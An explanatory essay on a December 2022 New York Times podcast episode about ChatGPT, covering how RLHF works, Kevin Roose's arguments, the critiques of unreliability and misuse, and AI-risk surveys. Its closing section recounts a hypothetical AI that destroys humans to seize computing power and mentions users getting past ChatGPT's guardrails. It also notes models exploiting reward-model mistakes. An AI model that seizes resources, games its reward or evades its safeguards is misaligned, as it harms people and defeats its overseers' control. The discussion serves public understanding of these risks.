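# The Daily's episode "Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?" (December 2022)

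## The episode, its guest and the chatbot it discussed

*Did Artificial Intelligence Just Get Too Smart?* is an episode of The Daily, the New York Times' weekday news podcast, in which a host usually interviews one Times journalist about one story. It came out on 16 December 2022 and runs for about 33 minutes. It is about ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language) that the San Francisco company OpenAI had opened to the public on 30 November. The guest was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times and a host of Hard Fork, its weekly technology podcast. The publisher's description names only Roose, though people sometimes attribute the episode to Cade Metz, who covers artificial intelligence for the Times. Metz wrote a separate report on chatbots, *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?*, which the Times published on 10 December.

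The New York Times attached two items of background reading to the episode, both Roose's own work. *The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022), his column of 5 December, has a subheading about awe, fear, stunts and attempts to get round the chatbot's guardrails (the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests). *Can ChatGPT Make This Podcast?* (2022) is a Hard Fork episode of 9 December that lasts about 58 minutes. Its guest was Aviv Ovadya, a technologist affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and its description raises the questions of who should decide how companies build such a chatbot, what could go wrong and what could go right. Metz's report is not on the list. Both items discuss the dangers more openly than The Daily's own description did.

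This account is based on that description and on Roose's other statements from those weeks, not on the episode's transcript. Those statements include the column, a remark to a Times newsletter and a long interview on Crooked Media's podcast *Positively Dreadful*, in an episode titled "Reading the GPT Leaves" that came out the same day as The Daily's.

The episode description calls ChatGPT "a major breakthrough" that has put "extraordinary powers in the hands of anyone with access to the internet". The claim about wide access is much easier to defend than the claim about a technical advance. The description lists four abilities: writing essays, writing television scripts, answering math questions and writing computer code. It doesn't mention how often the output is right. Accuracy is nearly all that matters in a math answer, though it hardly matters in a TV script, and Roose had already warned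 in his column that the chatbot was prone to wrong answers even on problems that looked simple. The teaching company DeepLearning.AI expressed the same reservation that month in a newsletter headlined *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*.

The words "too smart" in the title imply that artificial intelligence can be placed on a scale of smartness and that trouble would come from an excess of it. This leaves out the trouble a program can cause by being fluent and wrong, which is closer to not being smart enough. A more charitable reading takes "smart" loosely, as "capable". The question is then whether the product had become more capable than society was prepared for, which is roughly where Roose's column ended.

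On the stricter reading, specialists disagreed even about the starting point. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, in May and June 2022. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language, and on the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When asked to guess their colleagues' answers, they greatly overestimated how many believed that making models bigger would solve real-world problems.

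That split persisted after ChatGPT's release. The Times' morning newsletter of 8 December, Lopez's *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star* (2022), recommended Roose's verdict that ChatGPT was the best chatbot ever released and, on the next line, an Atlantic essay arguing that it was less smart than people thought. In August 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, still described the field as polarised, with some people believing that AI is smarter than humans and others that it is nowhere near human-like intelligence. The framing mattered more than usual because so many people were new to the subject. Google search data in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) show that public interest in AI jumped immediately after the launch, to far above the previous year's levels.

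### How ChatGPT worked

ChatGPT ran on a large language model, which is a type of neural network, a mathematical system that learns patterns from examples. The model was trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

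In an invented example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the network gives a probability of 55% to "Canberra", 30% to "Sydney", 5% to "Melbourne" and 10% to everything else. If the program picks the next word at random in proportion to those probabilities, about three answers in ten will name Sydney, in a sentence as well formed as the correct one.

These probabilities come from training. The training software hides the next word in a real text and computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word. If the word was "Canberra", the penalty is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. If a careless web page had "Sydney" instead, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, and the software then adjusts the network to make "Sydney" more likely. The penalty measures how well the network predicts the text, so training favours true statements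 only to the extent that the text is true, which it mostly is on well-documented subjects.

A model with no other training is awkward to use, because the most likely continuation of a request is often not a response that fulfils it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper that OpenAI researchers published in March of that year, gives an example. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing prompts, which was a reasonable guess about what would come next on a web page.

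The paper's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training in three steps that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people rated highly. The researchers applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, built with the same methods except for slight differences in data collection.

1. **Example answers.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts, some by the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them.

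2. **A reward model.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons each time, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a second network to give every answer a score, such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. If answer A scores d points above answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). One point of difference means about 73%, two points about 88%.

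3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first step answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the model towards higher scores. No person judged these answers. The researchers subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those it had after the first step, since a model that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

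Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples in the prompt. The two fine-tuning runs behind the large InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely been fitted to the tastes of the contractors who produced its training data. A separate group who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups came from the same staffing vendors, though, so the check was a better test for the tastes of individual contractors than for differences between contractors and the wider public.

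### Why fluent answers could still be false

RLHF reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but they remained common. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The same paper also reports that most of the InstructGPT models beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give true answers, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. People had preferred this small model's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. In these experiments, the models people preferred were usually more truthful, but not always.

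The reason is that none of the three steps checks whether an answer is true. The first rewards imitating good answers, the second rewards predicting which answers people will prefer, and the third rewards producing answers that match those predictions. Contractors who know the subject will mark down a false answer, but those who don't may well rank a confident mistake above a correct answer that sounds hesitant. Ouyang and colleagues also had their contractors put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

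OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to draw on. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Finally, the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the example answers reflect what the human trainer knows. When a trainer writes down a fact that the model never picked up, the model may learn to produce facts of that sort whether or not it has them. OpenAI also blamed the chatbot's long-windedness on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

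Questions with a false premise show a weakness in InstructGPT and some progress in ChatGPT. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave an absurd answer in a measured tone, describing what "some experts believe" and adding that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. OpenAI's launch post compares the two models' answers to a similar question, about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described him as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose that example, so it shows that ChatGPT could catch a false premise but not how often it did.

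### What was new in December 2022

Little of this was new when the episode came out. GPT-3 dated from 2020, the InstructGPT paper from March 2022, and the GPT-3.5 series model behind ChatGPT had finished training early that year. Roose wrote in his column that the technology was not strictly new, but that the public had never before had such a powerful tool through a free, easy-to-use web page.

The speed of adoption fits that explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records* compares the five days ChatGPT took to reach a million users with about 24 months for GPT-3, six months for the programming assistant Copilot and two and a half months for the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI had admitted people to GPT-3 in stages. The comparison can't isolate the effect of easier access, because ChatGPT was also a better product than GPT-3. Its conversational training let users ask follow-up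 questions and correct it.

The figure of one million users comes from OpenAI. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could trace it only to a post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. He saw no strong reason to doubt it, though he noted that Altman had a product to promote. Roose credited the figure to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, so his account doesn't provide an independent count. The popular claim that ChatGPT's growth broke all records is less well supported. HISTORY.com Editors (2025) repeat it in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, but Korzekwa had found that the game Pokémon GO grew faster.

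OpenAI's staff had not expected such a large response. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes The Atlantic's report that employees bet on how many users the chatbot would have in its first week, with the highest guess being 100,000. Altman's announcement called it "an early demo", and Brockman later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", both as quoted by Willison (2025). According to Business Insider, the team thought the real excitement would come with GPT-4, the next model. Some of this evidence is recollection, and staff may have wanted to seem modest after a success, but the betting pool suggests that the company did not believe it was releasing a major breakthrough. Employees had known the underlying models for months, unlike most of the people who signed up.

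OpenAI billed the release as a research preview and kept it free to collect feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Altman said each chat cost OpenAI a few cents, as DLTJ's technology newsletter *Chat-bots Powered by Artificial Intelligence* reported that December. He also said the company would have to start charging at some point.

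## Kevin Roose's case that ChatGPT was a turning point

Roose thought ChatGPT had changed what ordinary people believed about artificial intelligence. He told Lopez for the Times newsletter of 8 December that many of the field's promised benefits had been "eternally five years away", and that ChatGPT finally made a technology people had heard about real to them. The rush of sign-ups supports this modest claim.

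His column of 5 December went further. Roose wrote that chatbots had been terrible for most of the past decade, and impressive only to someone who cherry-picked their best responses. ChatGPT felt "Smarter. Weirder. More flexible." It could write jokes (some of them funny), guess at medical diagnoses and explain a scientific concept at several levels of difficulty. His fullest explanation of why he thought this mattered came in his interview with Brian Beutler, the host of Crooked Media's *Positively Dreadful*.

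### The rate of progress

Roose wanted people to judge AI by how fast it was improving, not by its current faults. In the Crooked Media interview he imagined a sceptic complaining that ChatGPT couldn't write a perfect essay on the philosophy of John Locke and would only get a B-minus in a college class. He replied that a B-minus was already impressive for something "invented like a week ago". He concluded that people should take seriously the possibility that the technology would work very well and keep improving at the same pace or faster.

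The B-minus was a figure of speech, not a test result, though a month later, on WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI* (2023), Roose mentioned professors who had given ChatGPT their exams and reported passing grades and some A's. The "week" is the bigger problem, because although the product was about two weeks old, its technology went back at least to GPT-3 in 2020. A B-minus after more than two years of public development is still fast progress, but much slower than a B-minus after a week. One grade also can't establish a rate of progress, which requires at least two measurements.

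He had better evidence in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (2022), his column of 24 August. He noted that DALL-E 2 produced pictures four times as detailed as those of the first DALL-E, which was only a year older. He also cited Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy. In two years she had raised her estimate of the chance of "transformational" AI by 2036 (AI that could, for example, eliminate most white-collar knowledge jobs) from 15% to 35%. Her estimate was partly a response to the same progress, so it isn't independent evidence of it. Roose credited the progress to deep learning and specialised hardware but gave no reason why either should keep improving AI at the same rate, so he was extrapolating when he looked beyond 2022.

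Roose also drew on the history of social media. He told Beutler that early on, people didn't think it would work. They saw no point in posting pictures of their breakfast on Instagram and expected everyone to get bored, so they didn't consider what would happen if it succeeded beyond all expectations. The comparison is weak as a forecast, because Roose chose a technology that had succeeded, and people have also dismissed plenty of products that failed. It works better as advice about preparation, because failing to plan for a success can do far more harm than wasting some effort on planning for one that never comes.

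### General models, narrow ones and ChatGPT's "memory"

Beutler asked why anyone had to build a powerful general system to get useful things like transcription or a therapy app. AI researchers have long debated whether to aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small set of tasks. Roose said many researchers had told him that a lot of tasks that look narrow aren't. A therapy bot has to cope with whatever a patient brings up, so its developers first have to build a model that can handle language in general, and that model then has many other uses.

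He also pointed to the customer-service chatbots on airline websites, which were narrow AI and soon ran out of answers and transferred the customer to a human. He said companies would now rebuild them on large language models, which would make them much better. He called it "true empirically" that larger and more general language models handle queries better.

That overstates what the airline example can show. Those bots used older technology and were also narrower, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of age and narrowness. A fairer test would compare a general model with one of the same generation trained only on airline enquiries. Roose also didn't distinguish size from generality. Ouyang and colleagues had found that people preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, so size alone did not determine which model people preferred. The researchers' point about therapy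 is stronger, because it explains why breadth should help when a user can say anything. It applies less to a task like transcription, where the kind of input and output never changes. Roose himself praised transcription software, which shows that a narrow tool can be very useful.

In his column, Roose had given ChatGPT's memory as another reason to expect therapy bots. Most chatbots were "stateless", he wrote, treating every request as a blank slate, whereas ChatGPT could remember what a user had told it before. This memory was the text of the current conversation. The language model itself is stateless, as Willison explains, so the input for each reply has to include the conversation so far. Suppose a user types "My sister Anna loves gardening" and, three messages later, "What should I buy my sister?" The model can suggest a trowel only because its input includes the first message.

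The model could also take in only a limited amount of text, known as its context window. A user on OpenAI's forum recalled the company's website giving a figure of up to 3,000 words (*ChatGPT forgets everything after a few hours?*). Each new conversation started with no memory of earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing memory across chats in February 2024 and extended it to all of a user's past conversations only in April 2025, at first for paying customers.

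The misunderstanding was common. In January 2023, a WNYC caller who was planning a novel with ChatGPT said it remembered everything they had discussed a week earlier, and Roose agreed that it remembered what each user had typed. Reopening an old conversation could give that impression, since the old text was still there to send. But the plan of a novel can soon exceed 3,000 words, and a therapy patient who opened a new chat would have had to explain everything again.

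### Protein folding as a test case

Beutler doubted that the utopian vision of AI promised anything as concrete as curing a disease. Roose disagreed and pointed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. Roose told Crooked Media that DeepMind had essentially solved this problem with "the same type of AI that goes into GPT-3". He then went further, saying that the same model that was generating chatbots could also fold proteins. In his August column, he had instead described DeepMind's program, AlphaFold, as "descended from the Go-playing one", referring to the lab's system for the board game Go.

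The first version of the claim is roughly right and the second is wrong. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that relies heavily on attention, a mechanism for weighing how much each part of an input matters to every other part. Language models use attention to relate words, and AlphaFold uses it to relate amino acids. Part of AlphaFold's training also came from language research. The network had to fill in hidden pieces of protein sequences, much as the language model BERT learned to fill in hidden words.

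The rest was purpose-built:

- **Input.** AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence together with the sequences of related proteins, lined up so that the network can see which positions change together.
- **Processing.** It keeps an estimate of the relation between every pair of amino acids and revises these estimates in groups of three, because distances in a real object have to fit together. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 from C, A can't be more than 10 from C.
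- **Output.** It produces the positions of atoms in space, not text.
- **Training data.** It learned from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment, and later from its own most confident predictions as well.

AlphaFold is therefore evidence that one family of techniques can work in very different fields, but not that a better chatbot would lead to better biology. It also doesn't fit well with Roose's argument for generality, because it is a narrow system that does one thing extremely well.

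His praise for the result was fair. In a 2020 blind test on unpublished structures, AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. But Jumper and colleagues say they addressed only the structure-prediction part of the folding problem. They also report that accuracy fell substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the program was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other kinds of chains.

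Roose then said that finding a new drug or a cancer cure would now be "much, much easier". He was extrapolating, and medicines have been slow to follow. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of Google's parent, Alphabet, announced $5 billion of new funding in November 2026. It reported positive preclinical results but was still driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) likewise describes a company trying to get from AI models to medicines in the clinic. Four years is a short time in drug development, so this doesn't refute Roose, but it suggests that finding a protein's shape was only one of several obstacles. Isomorphic Labs had said in February that its newer software helps to "bridge the gap between structure prediction and real-world drug discovery".

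### Creative work and who gains from automation

On jobs, Roose admitted he had been wrong to expect automation to reach manual work before creative work. He now thought many so-called creative jobs were mostly recombination, like that of a fashion designer who varies what Gucci did last spring. He included his own job, telling Crooked Media that on some days he responds to the news with a fairly predictable take. He expected opinion writers to be easier to replace than investigative reporters, who have to build relationships and get people to divulge secrets. On WNYC he said programmers weren't immune either, although the ones he had talked to weren't worried, because the chatbot made them faster and someone still had to check its output.

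Roose had some direct evidence for this. In 2021 he had used GPT-3 to write a book review for the Times, and he doubted that his editors would have suspected anything if he hadn't told them. The review shows that a model could do one of a columnist's tasks, but not whether it could replace the columnist. A job involves many tasks, and Roose's remark about investigative reporters implies that some of them are much harder to automate.

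Roose was more reassuring about art. Critics had called the camera the death of art, he said, but it created a new genre. Image generators worried him more, however, because they had learned from the work of living artists. Users had discovered that adding the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a request made the picture look far better, which Roose called a genuine problem for Rutkowski. Roose hoped companies would let artists opt out.

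Roose saw who would gain from all this as a political question, not a technological one, and gave two historical examples. During the Industrial Revolution, some workers waited about 50 years for factory productivity to raise their real wages. Workers in mid-20th-century American car factories gained almost immediately, and Roose said "the big reason why, obviously", was that they had unions.

Economic historians support the first case as a description. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the 19th century while output per worker and profits' share of national income rose. His figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US economy having an Engels pause* (2019), show that output per worker rose by 46% (about 0.6% a year) from 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose by 12% (about 0.2% a year).

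The explanation is disputed, though. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) used newer data and agreed that workers' purchasing power had lagged behind output, but found that labour's share of national income had changed little. Both can be true if the goods that workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. For example, a hypothetical weaver makes 100 yards of cloth, which sells for a penny a yard, and gets half the proceeds, 50 pence. A new loom raises output to 150 yards, and the price falls to 0.7 pence a yard. The cloth now brings in 105 pence, and the weaver gets 52.5. Output has risen by 50% and the weaver's share is unchanged, but if bread still costs the same, the wage buys only 5% more of it.

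If Crafts is right, better bargaining would have helped less than Roose implied, because employers hadn't taken a much larger share. Crafts also says modest productivity growth limited wages. Roose's two cases differ in country and century as well as in unions, so they can't show how much bargaining contributed to the contrast. They do support his broader point that productivity gains don't reach workers automatically or on a fixed schedule. He told Beutler that technology generally makes people better off in the long run, "but people don't live in the long run". He wanted systems to help those who lost their jobs recover.

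### Homework and the personal tutor

In his column, Roose called ChatGPT "ominously good" at the open-ended analytical questions teachers assign, and reported that many educators expected it to end homework and take-home exams. By the time of the Crooked Media interview, he had heard from students using it for all their homework and from teachers planning to switch to oral exams and in-class essays. This part of his case relied mostly on what people were already doing.

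Roose weighed this against the benefit of tutoring. He had been using ChatGPT as a personal tutor for a week and found it amazing at explaining things he had been meaning to learn about for years. He said every student could have a tutor that would explain anything, at any level of difficulty, "in a reliable way".

ChatGPT was unreliable, as Roose's column had warned. A week of satisfied use doesn't show otherwise, because someone learning a subject can't easily tell when an explanation is wrong. On WNYC, Roose compared chatbots to calculators and argued that schools should teach pupils to use chatbots but still hold some exams without them. That policy is sensible, but the comparison has the same problem, because pupils can trust a calculator's answer. Roose acknowledged in the same programme that ChatGPT sometimes failed at simple sums.

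### What Roose left open

In the column, Roose left open whether ChatGPT was the beginning of the end of white-collar knowledge work and a precursor to mass unemployment, or "just a nifty tool" for students, Twitter jokesters and customer service departments until something better came along. He added that it wasn't even OpenAI's best model, since GPT-4 was rumoured to be coming out the next year, and ended with "We are not ready."

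That last line is more confident than the paragraph before it. Society wouldn't need much preparation for a tool that was merely useful, so the warning depends on the next models being much more powerful, which was still a prediction in December 2022. Roose's August column gives a better idea of what being ready would involve. He asked politicians and regulators to learn how the systems worked, companies to explain them without playing down the risks, and journalists to stop relying on science-fiction clichés. He told Beutler that he was a little pessimistic about politicians and regulators learning how AI worked, because lawmakers were still figuring out social media.

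Beutler ended by asking Roose whether he worried about the "robot apocalypse". "Sure," Roose told Crooked Media. "I think you have to be." It didn't keep him up at night, but he thought everyone needed to pay attention to it. Earlier he had said that serious philosophers and researchers believed a rogue AI could end civilisation, that others thought this totally overblown, and that many in between wanted safeguards. He didn't choose between these views or put a probability on disaster. He preferred to look for good uses of the technology and press the companies to make harmful ones harder.

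## The case for caution in ChatGPT's first weeks

People urged caution about ChatGPT in December 2022 for different reasons. Some thought it made too many mistakes for anyone to rely on it. Others feared that people would misuse it, or doubted that its makers could control it and its successors. The phrase "too smart" in the episode's title describes the fear of misuse fairly well. It only partly fits the worry about control, since a system doesn't have to be smart to behave in ways its makers didn't intend, and it is nearly the opposite of the complaint about reliability.

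### Too unreliable to trust

Metz opened his report of 10 December with Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose work helped inspire ChatGPT. Howard let his seven-year-old daughter ask the chatbot whatever she liked. She asked about trigonometry, black holes and why hens sit on their eggs, and it answered each question in clear prose. Like Roose, Howard came to see ChatGPT as a personal tutor, but he also told his daughter: "Don't trust everything it gives you. It can make mistakes." That advice works best when a parent like Howard is nearby to say which answers to distrust.

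Metz's examples of mistakes came from Aaron Margolis, a data scientist who asked two chatbots to talk as if they were Mark Twain. ChatGPT said the title frog in one of Twain's short stories could talk. LaMDA, Google's chatbot, described Twain working for the jeans maker Levi Strauss in San Francisco. Twain and Strauss lived there at the same time but never worked together. The Strauss error is harder to spot because it is partly true, while anyone who reads the story can catch the one about the frog. Two examples are too few to tell how often such errors occurred.

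Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, received many answers with these errors, and on 5 December it temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes the moderators as saying that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators considered the answers "substantially harmful" to the site and to people looking for solutions.

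The ban covered even answers that would otherwise have been acceptable. This makes sense if answers take much longer to check than to post. If a user can post a plausible answer in one minute and a volunteer needs ten minutes to test it, one careless user can keep ten volunteers busy, and sorting the good answers from the bad takes more effort than the good ones are worth.

*Unraveling the Impact*, a later study of Stack Overflow's ban, reports that answers received more upvotes after the ban, but that users posted fewer questions and answers and fewer people contributed for the first time. Some of the missing questions may have gone to ChatGPT. The upvotes show that readers liked the answers more, but not that the answers were more accurate, because the moderators' complaint was that wrong answers looked good.

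The Times newsletter had recommended Ian Bogost's Atlantic essay *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think* (2022) alongside Roose's column. Bogost opened with paragraphs written by ChatGPT, which complained that the enthusiasm for ChatGPT was misplaced, and then revealed their source. He argued that how convincing a text seems depends on where people read it. Prose that startles someone in a chat window can look terrible in a magazine, and a teacher may accept an essay mainly because it exists and is competent. As his argument would predict, one reader admitted in Pixel Envy's *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All* to worrying during the generated opening that Bogost had lost his edge.

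Bogost called language models "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones" in an essay that Willison (2023) quotes. He meant that people can play with text on them, as on a synthesizer, but shouldn't go to them for answers. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* gives the essay's subtitle as "Treat it like a toy, not a tool". That advice goes too far for work that the user can check quickly. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and someone who asks for ten possible titles can pick one and discard the rest.

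Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, explained on the 6 January 2023 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, a Times Opinion podcast, why he thought the errors would persist. According to the episode's description, *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (The New York Times), he had founded several AI companies and was not against AI itself. In the extracts that Bownds (2023) published as *A skeptical take on the AI revolution*, Marcus calls the system behind ChatGPT "the king of pastiche". He thinks it combines pieces of text, sometimes substituting similar pieces, without understanding what connects them.

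Klein objected that people do this too. If someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, which he didn't really understand, his answer would mostly be an average of what he had read and heard. Marcus replied that for many subjects people also have an internal model of the thing itself, while a pastiche machine has only the text. He said he was building a model of Klein as they spoke, and constantly updating it.

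Klein then cited *On Bullshit*, an essay in which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who know the truth and steer away from it, from bullshitters, whose statements have no real relationship to the truth and may even be correct. Klein feared that ChatGPT would "drive the cost of bullshit to zero" without making accurate information any easier to produce. In *ChatGPT at age two*, Marcus quotes his own reply: "It's exactly right. These systems have no conception of truth."

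On Frankfurt's account, "Lie" is the wrong verb in the print headline of Metz's report, "Chat Bots Can Amaze, But Also Lie". "Bullshit" doesn't fit perfectly either. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to, and it is doubtful that ChatGPT tried to do that. Klein and Marcus kept only the indifference to truth from Frankfurt's account, which matches how OpenAI built the chatbot, since next-word prediction and human ratings reward truth only indirectly.

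The show's notes also list Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, about the many-layered neural networks that all these systems depend on. The title sounds broader than the argument he made to Klein. Bownds records that Marcus granted that bigger networks get better at approximating the sound of language. But he said size alone would not make them reliable or truthful, because they lack models of the world.

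Marcus's description of ChatGPT's faults was better supported than his explanation of them or his account of what the method could never do. Training a network to predict text doesn't determine what it has to learn to predict well, and a rough model of the world might help. Language researchers were evenly split over whether language models understand anything. Ouyang and colleagues had also roughly halved the rate of made-up content on some tasks, though they did it with human feedback rather than a bigger model.

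### Capable enough to misuse

Howard also warned Metz that someone "could program millions of these bots to appear like humans" and have them hold conversations designed to win people over to a point of view. He had been saying so for years and now thought it was "just waiting to happen".

Propagandists can use an unreliable system because they don't need its statements to be true. Marcus thought the unreliability made matters worse. In *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022), he called such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he argued that because they had no mechanism for checking the truth of what they produced, people could easily automate them to generate misinformation on an unprecedented scale.

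Marcus said on Klein's show that Russian trolls had spent something like $1 million a month during the 2016 US election and could now buy their own version of GPT-3 for less than $500,000. That is about two weeks of the old budget for a practically unlimited supply of text. But a campaign also needs accounts and an audience, so cheap text helps only to the extent that a shortage of writing was holding it back. Howard's scenario is stronger because personal conversation takes so much labour. A million ten-minute conversations would take human trolls about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Neither Howard nor Marcus had evidence yet that such conversations would change many minds.

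Marcus also saw a potential for harm even if no one is persuaded. If every answer looks as authoritative as a Wikipedia page, he told Klein, people won't know how to judge it. They may treat everything as true by default, or dismiss it all as false.

Better guardrails on ChatGPT would help, but even if OpenAI had perfect control over its own product, someone else could still build bots like Howard's. Metz reported that the ideas, research papers and computer code behind these systems had circulated freely for years, and that others had reproduced the companies' latest technology.

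Beutler raised a version of this fear with Roose, suggesting that someone would build an AI to subvert American elections, perhaps by the end of the decade. Roose told Crooked Media that it might already have happened, since AI ran Facebook's news feed. But Howard was worried about machines that write messages and argue back, whereas a news feed selects and ranks messages that people have written.

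### Hard to control

The Times newsletter of 8 December covered the more distant worry. "We might fail to train A.I. systems to do what we want," Cotra told Lopez, adding that people might accidentally train them to pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Researchers call this the alignment problem, where alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

Lopez illustrated the case for caution with a thought experiment by Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. People ask a program to estimate a number. The program works out that it could do this best with more of the world's computing power, finds that humans are already using that power, and destroys them so that it can work undisturbed. Its goal is harmless and it has no malice towards anyone, but people stand in the way of a resource that would help with almost any goal.

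The story assumes that the program pursues only the estimate and can overpower anyone who might stop it. ChatGPT was far from being such a program. Lopez mentions that it wrongly told one user that Chad was the only country whose name starts and ends with the same letter.

To make the danger seem more immediate, Lopez pointed out that users had already got past ChatGPT's guardrails and made it produce racist and sexist statements. This shows that OpenAI couldn't reliably make its chatbot follow OpenAI's rules. It is much weaker evidence for Piper's scenario, because the bad aim came from the users rather than the chatbot.

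Lopez's other evidence was a survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. For this survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. The responses arrived between 12 June and 3 August 2022, so none was a reaction to ChatGPT.

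Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then rated its overall long-run impact on humanity by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Of the respondents, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it 0%. The median for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%, compared with a mean of 24% for the best outcome.

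Lopez didn't mention that the question assumed such machines would be built. A researcher who answered 10%, but saw only an even chance that anyone would ever build them, would put the risk from them at 5%. Lopez also left out the response rate. If all 738 people answered this question, the 48% were about 354 people, or 8% of those contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 8% to 91%, depending on what the others thought.

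Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains that the invitation described the topic very broadly, without mentioning AI risk, and that the organisers usually offered payment, both of which should have attracted people with no special interest in disaster. The share was 38% in a later rerun, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there’s a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

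The probabilities are rough. When AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from a failure to control AI, and their median answer was 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

Another question, closer to Piper's story, concerned an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system will seek resources to succeed at its assigned task, and that its goals may not match human values. About 82% of respondents called this at least a moderately important problem, but only 27% thought that working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

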